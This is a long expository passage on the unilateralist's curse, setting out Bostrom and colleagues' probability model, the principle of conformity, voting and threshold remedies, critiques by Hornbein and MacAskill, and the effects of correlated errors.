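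Bostrom and colleagues call the curse "the obverse" of this theorem. They describe the theorem as a claim about a group's average estimate, although Condorcet's version concerns majority votes. The contrast holds either way, because averages and majorities both limit the influence of extreme opinions, whereas under the curse the actor with the most extreme opinion makes the decision.

Suppose that 21 actors consider an initiative worth −1. Each has an 84.1% chance of judging it correctly, so Condorcet's conditions are met. A majority will wrongly favour the initiative in about one in 10,000 cases, but the probability that at least one actor will is 97.3%. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate but the highest becomes less accurate. The highest of five estimates is too high by 1.16 on average, and the highest of twenty by 1.87.

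Both results assume that errors are independent. People who share evidence and training tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority is less reliable and twenty actors have fewer than twenty separate chances of error.

### When any one member can block

In a spoiler case, an initiative needs everyone's cooperation, so it goes ahead only if even the least favourable estimate of its value is positive. The probability of this is (1 − F(−V*))^N. If V* is +1, a group of five carries out the initiative 42.2% of the time, and a group of twenty only 3.2%.

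The group of five therefore fails to carry out this good initiative in 57.8% of cases. Five actors who can each go ahead alone start an initiative worth −1 exactly as often, because avoiding a harmful initiative also depends on all five, who must each hold back.

The published article adds the United Nations Security Council as an example, since any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory. It appealed to the common good, arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests instead, so we can't tell from the number of vetoes how often one member's misjudgement has blocked a useful resolution.

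Bidders also bid too much in some situations and too little in others. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports average bids from experiments that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published in 1994. In a version where bidders were prone to the winner's curse, the average bid was 3.78, compared with about 3 for fully rational players. In a "loser's curse" version, where the typical mistake is to bid too little, it was 0.74 instead of about 1. With neither curse, it was 2.03, close to the rational bid of 2. A general eagerness to buy therefore doesn't explain the errors. These were individual buyers seeking a profit, so their behaviour supports the claim about spoilers only by analogy.

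### Acts that others can undo

If others can reverse an act, the curse is milder because each mistake does less harm, though mistakes are just as likely. When five actors face an initiative worth −1 that nobody can undo, the expected loss is 0.58. If someone can stop it quickly, so that the damage and the burden of repairing it total 0.2, the expected loss drops to 0.12. The reduction is smaller if the damage appears slowly, since much of it may have happened before anybody notices.

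Letting any one actor reverse an initiative can also cause errors, because the most pessimistic actor can cancel a good one. The group then has the problem of the spoiler case as well as the original curse.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a rule for people in unilateralist situations who act for the common good. It tells them to "reduce your likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" by enough to lift the curse. A policy lifts the curse if, judged in advance, everyone following it would remove any surplus or shortage of initiatives that the curse would otherwise cause.

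This principle of conformity doesn't forbid anyone to act alone, and actors who follow it will still make some mistakes. It is meant to correct only the extra errors that arise because several actors can each make the decision. It doesn't address a free driver who knowingly puts its own interests first.

Requiring everyone to follow the policy is demanding. If one of five actors gives up acting alone and the other four do not, the chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead falls only from 57.8% to 49.9%. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways for a group to do better, each suited to different circumstances.

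### Pooling information

Actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. If five actors average their estimates, their errors partly cancel out, and the chance that they wrongly approve an initiative worth −1 is only 1.3%.

But the actors may not know who else is in a position to act, and communication takes time. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. The scientists with the airborne HIV could not consult every other expert about publishing without spreading the discovery. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* adds that current scientific incentives discourage researchers from seeking early advice, even though a single well-meaning scientist can irreversibly release a hazard.

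Discussion may also fail to produce agreement. Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree about a project's value after being thoroughly briefed and discussing it together.

### Correcting one's own estimate

An actor who can't consult the others can still consider what their behaviour implies. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that fully rational people who start from the same assumptions must reach the same conclusion if each knows the others' conclusions and knows that they are rational too. Real people rarely start from identical assumptions, so Bostrom and colleagues look for a correction that doesn't require communication.

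The idea comes from auctions. A rational bidder works out what the object is likely to be worth if their bid is the highest, and bids less accordingly. Similarly, an actor considering an initiative should recognise that its decision to go ahead only makes a difference if all the others decline.

Suppose half of all initiatives are worth +1 and half are worth −1, and one of five actors has formed a favourable view. On its own, this view makes the initiative 84.1% likely to be good. If the other four have all formed unfavourable views, the probability falls to 0.7%, because one of those views cancels the actor's favourable one and leaves three against the initiative. The actor's decision to go ahead changes the outcome only in this second case, where it is almost certainly a mistake.

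This calculation assumes that the others would act on any favourable estimate. If they are also correcting for the curse, their inaction is weaker evidence against the initiative, because some may be holding back despite a favourable estimate. Each actor then needs a threshold for acting that is right when everyone else uses it too. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that this will often be impractical, because people have a limited ability to calculate and can seldom express an initiative's value as a single number.

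### Deferring in action

Actors can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". They begin with a deliberately silly rule, under which only the tallest person able to undertake the initiative may decide. This removes the curse, because one person's judgement is no more likely to be too favourable than too unfavourable. But it would be hard to persuade anyone to adopt the rule, and it doesn't protect against poor judgement by the tallest person.

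They then suggest three more realistic norms:

- Follow existing laws, customs and institutions, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so.
- Promote a majority vote among the actors able to undertake the initiative, accept the result and encourage others to accept it.
- If no vote is possible, imagine one, and go ahead only if a majority would be in favour.

One example of the first norm is an agreement among a group of scientific journals to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on publishing them. The journals made the agreement after two studies that some people thought could help the makers of biological weapons. It had no legal force. Even a binding national law may not be enough when the effects cross borders, because the country with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to permit it, which creates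 a new unilateralist situation among governments.

Armstrong accepts the argument for the curse but thinks that existing institutions already control it in many areas. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for further testing, because many later stages are designed to detect such dangers. Those stages also prevent the researcher from imposing the drug on anyone, so the example lacks a central feature of a unilateralist situation. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where society has not yet built comparable safeguards. He places future artificial intelligence in all three categories.

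Actors can create a procedure where none exists. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where the participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. They decided by consensus rather than by the majority vote that the second norm calls for. Who should vote is a separate question, since millions of people who can't undertake an initiative may still have to live with its effects.

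The imaginary vote needs no communication, but it depends on how well each actor can guess what the others think. If everyone guesses correctly, it works as well as a real vote. If an actor assumes that the others share its view, it will always imagine a majority on its own side, and the norm has no effect. The norm helps only if the most optimistic actors realise that they are unusually optimistic.

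### Why a confident actor should defer

All three norms require some people to hold back from an initiative they sincerely believe would do good. One justification comes from rule consequentialism, the view that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. A rule that lets everyone act on their own favourable opinion of an initiative would lead to more harmful initiatives than a rule that requires deference, so each actor has a reason to accept deference even when they dislike the result.

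Bostrom and colleagues also compare their norms with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. According to Raz, one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that apply to them by obeying the first than by relying on their own judgement. An actor in a unilateralist situation can likewise serve the common good more reliably by accepting the group's decision.

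This justification is strongest when the actors' judgements are equally good, as they are in the model. Someone with much better evidence than the others has less reason to defer. They could share that evidence, but this may be impossible when the evidence is itself the dangerous secret. The norms can then require someone who is well informed and right to hold back.

### Comparing the rules

The table applies six rules to a group of five. The last column gives the average value per initiative when half are worth −1 and half +1. Perfect judgement would score 0.50, and never doing anything would score 0.

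| Rule | Goes ahead if V* = −1 | Goes ahead if V* = +1 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 57.8% | about 100% | 0.21 |
| One designated member decides | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.34 |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.47 |
| Four votes out of five needed | 0.3% | 81.9% | 0.41 |
| Group acts on its average estimate | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.49 |
| Any member can block | 0.01% | 42.2% | 0.21 |

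Each safeguard prevents some harmful initiatives but also blocks some good ones, and the share of good ones lost varies widely. Letting one designated member decide loses 15.9% of the good initiatives, because the decision doesn't draw on what the other four know. A majority vote prevents more harm and loses only 3.1% of the good ones. Giving everybody a veto stops almost all harmful initiatives but also loses more than half of the good ones, so overall it does no better than letting everyone act alone.

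The majority vote performs well because it uses all five judgements. If three members are in favour and two against, two of the favourable votes cancel the two against, and the remaining one makes the initiative 5.3 times as likely to be good as bad. Requiring a fourth vote would be worthwhile only if a harmful initiative did more than 5.3 times as much damage as a missed opportunity. Weitzman's supermajority rule, by contrast, requires three quarters of the votes when too much cooling is three times as bad as too little. In his model votes express what each voter wants, whereas here they are also evidence about what is good for everyone.

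Voting loses some of its advantage if the available evidence misleads everybody. Suppose a harmful initiative looks so attractive that each of five members has a 60% chance of favouring it. A majority then approves it 68% of the time, which is worse than letting one designated member decide (60%) but much better than letting each member act alone, since at least one would go ahead 99% of the time.

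The case for caution also depends on how many initiatives are good. If each is worth either +1 or −1, letting everyone act alone is better than letting one designated member decide when more than about 73% are good, and better than a majority vote only when more than about 95% are. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks and dissidents have often brought about what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that their published article drops the draft's discussion of Galileo but keeps that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War.

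Caution can also do harm that the model leaves out. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the discovery in 2013 of what appeared to be a new type of botulinum toxin, a potent poison. The discoverers reported that no existing antitoxin worked against it, and they published their findings without the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make a weapon. This also limited how many research groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later obtained samples of the bacteria, their results contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. In the model, the actors' errors stay the same size whatever the group decides, but in this case withholding the sequence made it harder for other scientists to find out how dangerous the toxin was.

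## The case for leaving room to act alone

A norm against acting alone restrains people whether or not they are right. In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, David Hornbein argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the drawbacks. He thinks a blanket principle of conformity would be "one more source of drag on progress". He wants people who oppose a project to point to the specific harm it would do instead of relying on a general rule of deference.

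### People whose peers would have outvoted them

Hornbein names four people who did good by defying those around them. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Oskar Schindler saved Jewish workers from the Nazis, Ignaz Semmelweis urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman led people out of slavery.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss an equally awkward case in their 2013 draft. The principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth moves round the sun, an implication they call "embarrassing". Even in the published article, they concede that, judged against history, it is "not at all clear" that universal adoption of the principle would have done more good than harm.

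The best reply is that few of these people were in a unilateralist situation. Schindler and Tubman did not share a goal with the people they defied, so their cases involve a conflict of values, not differing estimates of the common good. A commenter on Hornbein's post thinks the same is true of Galileo and the Church. Semmelweis could not impose handwashing on a hospital that rejected it, and Galileo's readers were free to disbelieve him. Petrov held back from a step that might have led to nuclear war, so his case is little evidence for the benefits of going ahead.

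However, this reply also narrows the principle. If the principle doesn't cover Galileo's case because he and his opponents had different values, it also doesn't cover many modern disputes in which both sides claim to serve the common good.

The case for acting alone is stronger when failures do little harm. Armstrong points out that a market economy depends on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Most of those ideas probably are worthless, so the curse gives each entrepreneur good reason to doubt their own idea, but society still gains from their attempts.

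How large the gains must be depends on the alternative. Suppose there are five actors and, again, half of all initiatives are good and half harmful. The actors are as likely to misjudge each kind as before, and only the stakes change. Letting each of them act alone then beats a majority vote if the benefit from a success is more than about 18 times the harm from a failure. It beats leaving the decision to one designated person if the benefit is more than about 2.6 times the harm.

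The lower figure may often be the relevant one. Another commenter on Hornbein's post imagines a society in which 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. An action the guru favours seems to have broad support, but the majority contains only one independent judgement. Overruling a dissenter there is closer to letting one person decide than to holding a vote among five.

Past gains from acting alone may also be a poor guide if mistakes are becoming harder to reverse. In the same discussion, one participant suggests that unilateral action may be "good until it suddenly isn't". Another replies that people in every age could have said this about their own inventions. A third argues that the inventor of the machine gun only made it arrive sooner, because somebody else would soon have invented it, but that some future inventions could end human history or make it much safer.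 None of them offers a way to measure whether mistakes are becoming harder to reverse.

### Luck, or one bias cancelling another

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the good historical record may be partly an illusion. People may remember the successes better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. But rare, large successes can still outweigh frequent failures. If nine unilateral acts each do 1 unit of harm and a tenth does 20 units of good, the world gains 11 units overall.

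In the draft, Bostrom and colleagues offer two explanations for why acting alone may have done more good than harm, both consistent with their argument.

One possible explanation is luck, since a gambler who is irrationally confident about a roll of the dice may still win. Such luck seems unlikely to last for centuries, but they reply that the bets may not have been independent. Everyone who defied authority to promote new knowledge may in effect have been betting that science and innovation would turn out well. A person who makes a thousand separate even-money bets, each with a 45% chance of winning, has less than one chance in a thousand of coming out ahead, but the chance is 45% if all the bets depend on the same fact.

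The other explanation is that the curse, which produces too many initiatives, offsets another bias, deference to authority, which produces too few. If scholars in earlier centuries were far too deferential, the curse may have brought the number of initiatives closer to the best level.

These explanations lead to different advice. If mavericks were merely lucky, people should adopt the principle of conformity now, because past luck is no reason to expect more. If the curse was offsetting excessive deference, adopting the principle helps only where that deference has faded. Where it persists, removing the curse alone could make matters worse. The draft compares this to putting a new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other. Correcting both biases together would be better, but no one knows how to do it.

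The historical record cannot show which explanation is right, because acting alone would have turned out well under either one. It would also have turned out well if the mavericks had better judgement than their peers, but that possibility is excluded by the model's assumption that everyone is equally reliable. The published article drops the luck explanation and keeps the one about offsetting biases, which researchers can at least test by studying how much pressure people face today to conform.

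### When people already hold back

Hornbein thinks this pressure is still strong. He cites reflexive conformity in psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, loyalty to friends and tribe, and the punishment of dissenters, which ranges from execution to lawsuits and lost promotions. Above all, he says, it is hard to find better ways of doing things.

In his blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, Zach Freitas-Groff suggests that people may already follow the principle without knowing it. If instinct makes them conform about as much as a unilateralist situation requires, consciously trying to conform would make them conform too much. He contrasts Bostrom's advice with that of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who blames conformity for disastrous group decisions and favours policies to prevent it.

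The model from the previous section shows how this overshoot happens. An actor's action threshold is how good an initiative must look before the actor goes ahead. The threshold was zero in the original model. Social pressure or a norm of deference raises it. The table gives the results for five actors who each act alone, when half of all initiatives are worth −1 and half are worth +1.

| Action threshold | Goes ahead if V* = −1 | Goes ahead if V* = +1 | Average value |
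|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | about 100% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 10.9% | 96.9% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 57.8% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 10.9% | 0.05 |

If the actors begin with no reluctance, a norm that raises their threshold for acting by 1 doubles the average value. If social pressure has already raised the threshold to 1, the same norm reduces the value by a third, because the group now misses 42% of the good initiatives. The actors might also have already corrected for the curse themselves, which *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* treats as more realistic than Bostrom and colleagues do. Adding a norm would then correct for the curse twice.

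Bostrom and colleagues accept that the principle would do harm where a group already leans too far against acting alone, but they argue that this lean varies by context. They suggest that it may have weakened greatly in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for being original and publishing first.

A further reply is that there is no reason to expect ordinary social pressure to match the size of the curse. The right threshold for acting rises with the number of capable actors, so a threshold of 1 works well for five actors but is too low for twenty. Neither a researcher nor their disapproving colleagues may know how many others have made the same discovery.

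### Cartels and official secrets

Deference can also help the wrong people cooperate. In the draft, Bostrom and colleagues describe a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. The cartel is fragile if each boss leaves as soon as that seems best to him, which benefits society, but it lasts longer if they all learn to defer to the group. More generally, anyone who thinks that powerful groups already have too much power has a reason to oppose norms that help them act together.

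Daniel Ellsberg's case is harder, since he was one of a legitimate government's trusted officials. The Pentagon Papers showed that the American military position in Vietnam was hopeless. Most people cleared to read them presumably thought that leaking them would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone able to leak the papers, he would have concluded that he should keep them secret. But that vote would have excluded the people most likely to favour disclosure, such as the American public and opponents of the war abroad, because they had no access to the papers.

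The cartel case is easier to answer, because the principle applies only to people acting for the common good, and the bosses are not. A commenter on Hornbein's post extends this answer to Ellsberg's colleagues, many of whom had taken part in the conduct that the papers exposed. Their votes would have reflected their own interests as well as their judgement of the public good.

Bostrom and colleagues answer by including people outside the official circle in the imagined vote, since many of them might have supported the leak. This avoids the conclusion that Ellsberg should have stayed silent, but it makes the principle easier to manipulate, because an actor who can choose whose votes to imagine can usually find a group that agrees. Ellsberg could not have consulted the public without revealing the secret, so he would have had to guess how they would vote.

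Distrust of official secrecy can also support far more dangerous disclosures. In the late 1970s, staff at the magazine *The Progressive* believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, accepting that this might help other countries build one. Their argument resembled the case for Ellsberg's leak, but a reader could use what they published to make a weapon.

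### Consultation that becomes a veto

The idea of the curse has had the most practical influence in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. Members share broad goals and often work independently, so the model fits them better than it fits Galileo. Aaron Scher's *The Unilateralist's Curse, An Explanation*, written for the movement's forum, advises anyone with a promising idea to assume that someone else has probably already had it, and to find out why they didn't act on it. His examples of projects that need this caution include loud public warnings that AI will kill everyone and paying leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

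Similar reasoning appears in debates about funding. Spreading decisions among more funders increases the risk that one of them will support a harmful project, as a commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* points out, but when there is only one funder, its mistakes leave good projects without money.

In *EA and the current funding situation*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2022) thinks the effective altruism movement is generally too cautious. He describes a "bureaucrat's curse", in which everyone can veto everyone else's plans and the most pessimistic person decides. This can happen without a formal right of veto. Someone asks for feedback on a plan, one person objects strongly, and going ahead then feels irresponsible even when it would be right. At worst, MacAskill has seen people treat the danger of acting alone as a reason for the movement's organisations not to compete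 at all.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* illustrates how often a veto can block good initiatives. The post describes ten hypothetical organisations that campaign on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. Each has a 90% chance of judging a difficult initiative correctly. If any one of them can veto it, a good initiative goes ahead only about 35% of the time, compared with 99.8% under a majority vote.

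The bureaucrat's curse is another name for the spoiler case, and the principle of conformity already covers it, since under that principle a lone objector should hold back too. Scher recommends a majority decision when one of ten fund managers opposes a grant, and MacAskill also thinks that following the majority is right when opinions differ, so neither is defending a veto. But people forget to apply the norm when somebody objects to a project rather than proposes one. An objector seldom seems to be acting alone, because when an objection succeeds, nothing happens.

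MacAskill also observes that the harmful projects he has heard about tended to come from people who wanted power or did not care what others thought, rather than people who worried about the curse and went ahead anyway. If this pattern holds generally, a norm of deference mostly restrains people who were already careful. But his evidence is personal experience, and he could hardly have counted the harmful projects that the norm prevented.

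### Where the two sides agree and where they part

Both sides want people to keep thinking for themselves. A commenter under Hornbein's post advised, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", and Bostrom and colleagues have a similar slogan about complying in action and defying in thought. Pressure to agree undermines the voting that is supposed to replace acting alone, because a vote is informative only if the voters have formed their own opinions.

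They also agree that the stakes matter. Hornbein accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, on the other side, acknowledges that acting alone can be beneficial when the harm is minor and easy to reverse, or when the actor bears the downsides and everyone shares the benefits.

The remaining disagreement is largely about facts. Hornbein believes that pressure to conform is strong almost everywhere, while Bostrom and colleagues suspect that it is now weak or absent in science. Hornbein also believes that the dangers of sharing weapons technology are widely understood, and that well-meaning people acting alone add little to them. If he is wrong about that, there should be cases where someone released something dangerous believing it would do good.

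## Whether careful actors would correct for the curse unaided

The calculations behind the unilateralist's curse assume that each actor goes ahead whenever its own estimate is favourable. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* objects that a rational actor would not do this, even if it knew nothing about the others' opinions. It would apply the correction borrowed from auctions and judge the initiative assuming that everyone else had declined. How much this protects against the curse depends on what the actors know about each other and on whether real people reason this way.

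### Finding the right threshold

Suppose the true value of an initiative, V*, follows a standard normal distribution, so half of all initiatives are harmful. As before, each of N actors forms an estimate X = V* + d, where the errors d are independent and standard normal, but now all the actors use the same action threshold, T.

The initiative fails to go ahead only if every estimate is below T. The probability of this is Φ(T − V*)^N, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The average value of the policy is therefore

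E[V* × (1 − Φ(T − V*)^N)].

A tiny change in T alters the outcome only when one actor's estimate is right at the threshold and all the others are below it. At the best threshold, initiatives in this position must be worth zero on average, because otherwise the group could gain by moving T up or down:

E[V* | X₁ = T and all other estimates are below T] = 0.

With two actors, the calculation has four steps:

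1. Given only the first actor's estimate, T, the true value has an average of T/2 and a variance of 1/2. The average is halfway between the estimate and zero, because the estimate is as noisy as the initiatives are varied.
2. The second actor's estimate adds a new error with a variance of 1. It therefore has an average of T/2, a variance of 3/2 and a standard deviation of 1.225.
3. Now suppose that the second estimate is below T. The cut-off is T/2 above the average, or T/2.449 standard deviations. This lowers the expected second estimate by 1.225 φ(T/2.449)/Φ(T/2.449), where φ is the height of the bell curve.
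4. One third of that reduction carries over to V*, because V* accounts for one third of the variance in the second estimate.

Setting the resulting average of V* to zero gives T/2 = 0.408 φ(T/2.449)/Φ(T/2.449), or

T = 0.8165 φ(T/2.449)/Φ(T/2.449).

The solution is T = 0.54, which matches the figure Bostrom and colleagues report. They give a threshold of about 1 for four actors. The same condition gives about 1.13 for five and 1.8 for twenty. The last two are close to 1.16 and 1.87, the average amounts by which the highest of five and the highest of twenty estimates are too high.

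A careful actor in a group of five therefore turns down some initiatives that its own evidence supports. An estimate of 1.13 would, by itself, suggest a true value of about 0.57. But the actor treats 1.13 as the break-even point, because its decision matters only if the other four, who are equally capable judges, all had lower estimates.

### Removing the surplus without removing the errors

The table compares this threshold with other ways for a group of five to decide. The average values differ from those in the earlier comparison because an initiative's value now varies continuously instead of being exactly +1 or −1.

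| Rule | Initiatives that go ahead | Wrong decisions | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any favourable estimate | 83% | 33.9% | 0.21 |
| One designated member decides | 50% | 25.0% | 0.28 |
| Each uses a threshold of 1.13 | 51% | 18.6% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 50% | 15.6% | 0.35 |
| Group acts on its average estimate | 50% | 13.4% | 0.36 |
| Perfect judgement | 50% | 0% | 0.40 |

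The threshold removes almost all of the surplus, since 51% of initiatives go ahead and 50% should. In this sense, careful actors can correct for the curse without communicating. But they still make more mistakes than they would if they shared their estimates. When actors are careful, an initiative worth −1 goes ahead 8.0% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they are naive and 1.3% when the group acts on its average estimate.

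The remaining errors arise because each actor sees only its own estimate, which no choice of threshold can change. If the five estimates are 1.2, −1, −1, −1 and −1, the initiative goes ahead even though their average is negative, and if all five are exactly 1, nobody acts.

### What rational actors would do

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses a simpler game, based on a 1998 model of jury voting by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Several scientists independently decide whether to write a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each has a favourable or unfavourable impression of the paper, which is correct with probability p. They all want the same outcome, and the paper is published if at least one of them writes it.

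In the post's example, 15 scientists have impressions that are 75% accurate. If everyone with a favourable impression wrote the paper, a harmful paper would appear 98.7% of the time. But under this rule, the other 14 would stay silent only if they all had unfavourable impressions. The probability that the paper is beneficial would then be less than one in a million, so a scientist who supposes that the others have declined should stay silent too.

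This can't be the whole answer. If every scientist always stayed silent, their silence would reveal nothing about their impressions. A favourable impression would again make the paper 75% likely to be beneficial, and someone should write it. The solution in which all of them behave alike is to write it only some of the time. If beneficial and harmful mistakes matter equally, a scientist with a favourable impression should write the paper with probability

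g = (A − 1)/(pA − (1 − p)), where A = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(n − 1)).

With 15 scientists, A is 1.082 and g is about 15%. A harmful paper appears 42.6% of the time, and a beneficial one does not appear 17.7% of the time. The group makes the wrong decision in 30% of cases, compared with 49% for naive scientists and 25% for one scientist working alone. A majority vote would be wrong only 1.7% of the time. The post describes rational unilateralists as "still rather lousy" at avoiding mistakes.

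In the two-impression game, the chance that a group of careful scientists publishes a harmful paper approaches 42.3% as the group grows, whereas for naive scientists it approaches 100%. When errors are normally distributed, careful actors' share of wrong decisions falls from 18.6% in groups of five to about 15% in groups of twenty, because an extremely high estimate is much stronger evidence than a moderately high one. In the two-impression game, all favourable impressions are equally strong evidence.

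One commenter suggested that the post presented a proof of Bostrom's point as a rebuttal, since Bostrom's naive actors by definition ignore what others' behaviour implies. The author replied that the post was meant to correct the belief that the curse affects all altruists who act separately, not to rebut Bostrom.

### Why a good strategy may not hold

*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves a more general result for actors who share the same goals, are equally likely to see any piece of evidence and cannot communicate. If they all follow the best strategy they could share, none of them can improve the outcome by switching alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, so careful altruists have no reason to abandon the correction once everyone has adopted it.

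But the equilibrium can be weak. Armstrong shows that when the best strategy involves chance, one actor can change its odds without making the expected outcome worse. In the example above, one scientist could do this by writing the paper after every favourable impression, provided the other 14 kept to a 15% chance. If all 15 reasoned this way, a harmful paper would again appear 98.7% of the time.

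He also thinks actors could plausibly do better if they had different roles. In the game with 15 scientists, letting one decide for everybody reduces the error rate from 30% to 25%. However, assigning that role requires some communication or an existing convention, so the scientists would no longer be correcting for the curse unaided.

Armstrong's 2016 response relies on institutions rather than careful individuals. He imagines that most cities could afford to cool the planet, which would make it almost certain that at least one would want to. Yet he thinks it very unlikely that a single city would go ahead over the world's objections, because he would expect long international negotiations first, which would force governments to share information and their estimates of the benefits. This protection works only if the negotiations begin before anyone acts. He cites leaded petrol, introduced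 in the 1920s when governments were poorly equipped to control pollution, as a case in which the designer should have taken much more care.

### When actors make the same mistake

Another commenter on the post pointed out that its reasoning fails if the actors' errors aren't independent. Researchers at rival AI laboratories, for instance, may rely on the same data. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a note to their draft that real actors will often have overlapping information, but they leave this out of their calculations.

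A shared error can be added to the original model by writing each actor's error as

dᵢ = √ρ × c + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ.

Here c is an error that all actors share, eᵢ is actor i's own error, and ρ is the correlation between any two actors' errors. Both c and eᵢ are standard normal, so each actor is as accurate as before. The actors are naive again, with a threshold of zero.

Suppose that V* = −1 and ρ = 0.5. An actor declines if its error is less than 1, which happens when eᵢ is less than 1.414 − c. For a given c, the probability that all five decline is Φ(1.414 − c)^5. If c is −1, the initiative goes ahead only 3.9% of the time. If c is 0, it goes ahead 33.6% of the time, and if c is 1, 87.4%. Averaging over all possible values of c gives

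P = 1 − E[Φ(1.414 − c)^5] = 1 − 0.586 = 41.4%.

The table repeats the calculation for other correlations and adds the chance that a majority would wrongly approve the same initiative.

| Correlation between errors | At least one of five goes ahead | A majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 3.1% |
| 0.25 | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 10.6% |
| 0.75 | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

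Shared errors therefore weaken the curse. If the actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead is about the same as for three independent actors. If their errors are identical, the chance is the same as for a single actor.

The same overlap makes a vote less informative. The majority's error rate more than triples at a correlation of 0.5, because a second favourable vote partly repeats the first. In another note, Bostrom and colleagues cite Krishna Ladha's finding that majority voting can tolerate some correlation. In this example, a majority vote is still better than one person's judgement unless the errors are identical, but it loses much of its advantage.

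Averaging the estimates has the same limitation. With a correlation of 0.5, five actors who average their estimates wrongly approve the initiative 9.8% of the time, and even an unlimited number would do so 7.9% of the time. They would need evidence from outside the group to discover an error they all share.

A careful actor should adjust less for the curse when the actors' errors are correlated, because the others' restraint is then weaker evidence against acting. The best threshold for five actors falls from 1.13 to about 0.8 when the correlation is 0.5, and to zero when the errors are identical.

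### What a real actor does not know

To set these thresholds, each actor must know how many others there are, how accurate they are and how much their errors overlap. A scientist who makes a dangerous discovery may not know any of this. If each of five actors believes there is only one other, they will all use a threshold of 0.54. An initiative worth −1 then goes ahead 27.3% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they know the true number.

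Overestimating the number of other actors is also harmful. An actor that is alone but allows for four others will carry out an initiative worth +1 only 44.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% if it trusted its own estimate.

Knowing the number of capable actors isn't enough to correct for the curse, because some may never have thought of the initiative. In the earlier example, where initiatives were worth +1 or −1, the silence of four naive actors meant that an initiative the fifth favoured was almost certainly bad, but only because all four had considered it. The table relaxes that assumption.

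| Chance that each of the others considered it | Probability that it is good, if none of them acted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 84.1% |
| 10% | 79.9% |
| 50% | 45.4% |
| 100% | 0.7% |

The others are equally silent in every case, but the actor should go ahead in the first two and hold back in the last two. The reasoning is sound in every case, but it helps only if the actor can tell whether the others considered the initiative and rejected it. Someone who considers a dangerous idea and rejects it will often tell nobody, especially if describing it would spread the danger.

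### Whether people learn the correction

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can reliably do these calculations. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012) reports an experiment that removes the arithmetic and tests whether people think of the correction at all.

A computer draws one ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls. The subject and two computer voters then vote on its colour, and the subject earns $2 if the majority is right. The subject knows how many balls of each colour there are but doesn't see the one drawn. The computer voters do see it. If it is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a known probability and otherwise votes red.

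The subject's vote matters only if the two computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. The subject should therefore always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. After several rounds, 79% of subjects who received no feedback still failed to vote this way. Detailed feedback after every round reduced the figure only to 50%.

In a second version, subjects saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and only 22% failed. Esponda and Vespa then gave the original task, in which the votes were hidden, to the subjects who had succeeded, and 79% of them failed. Most subjects could learn from a disagreement they saw but not from one they had to imagine. This suggests that telling an actor that several colleagues have considered and rejected an initiative could work better than asking the actor to imagine that they have.

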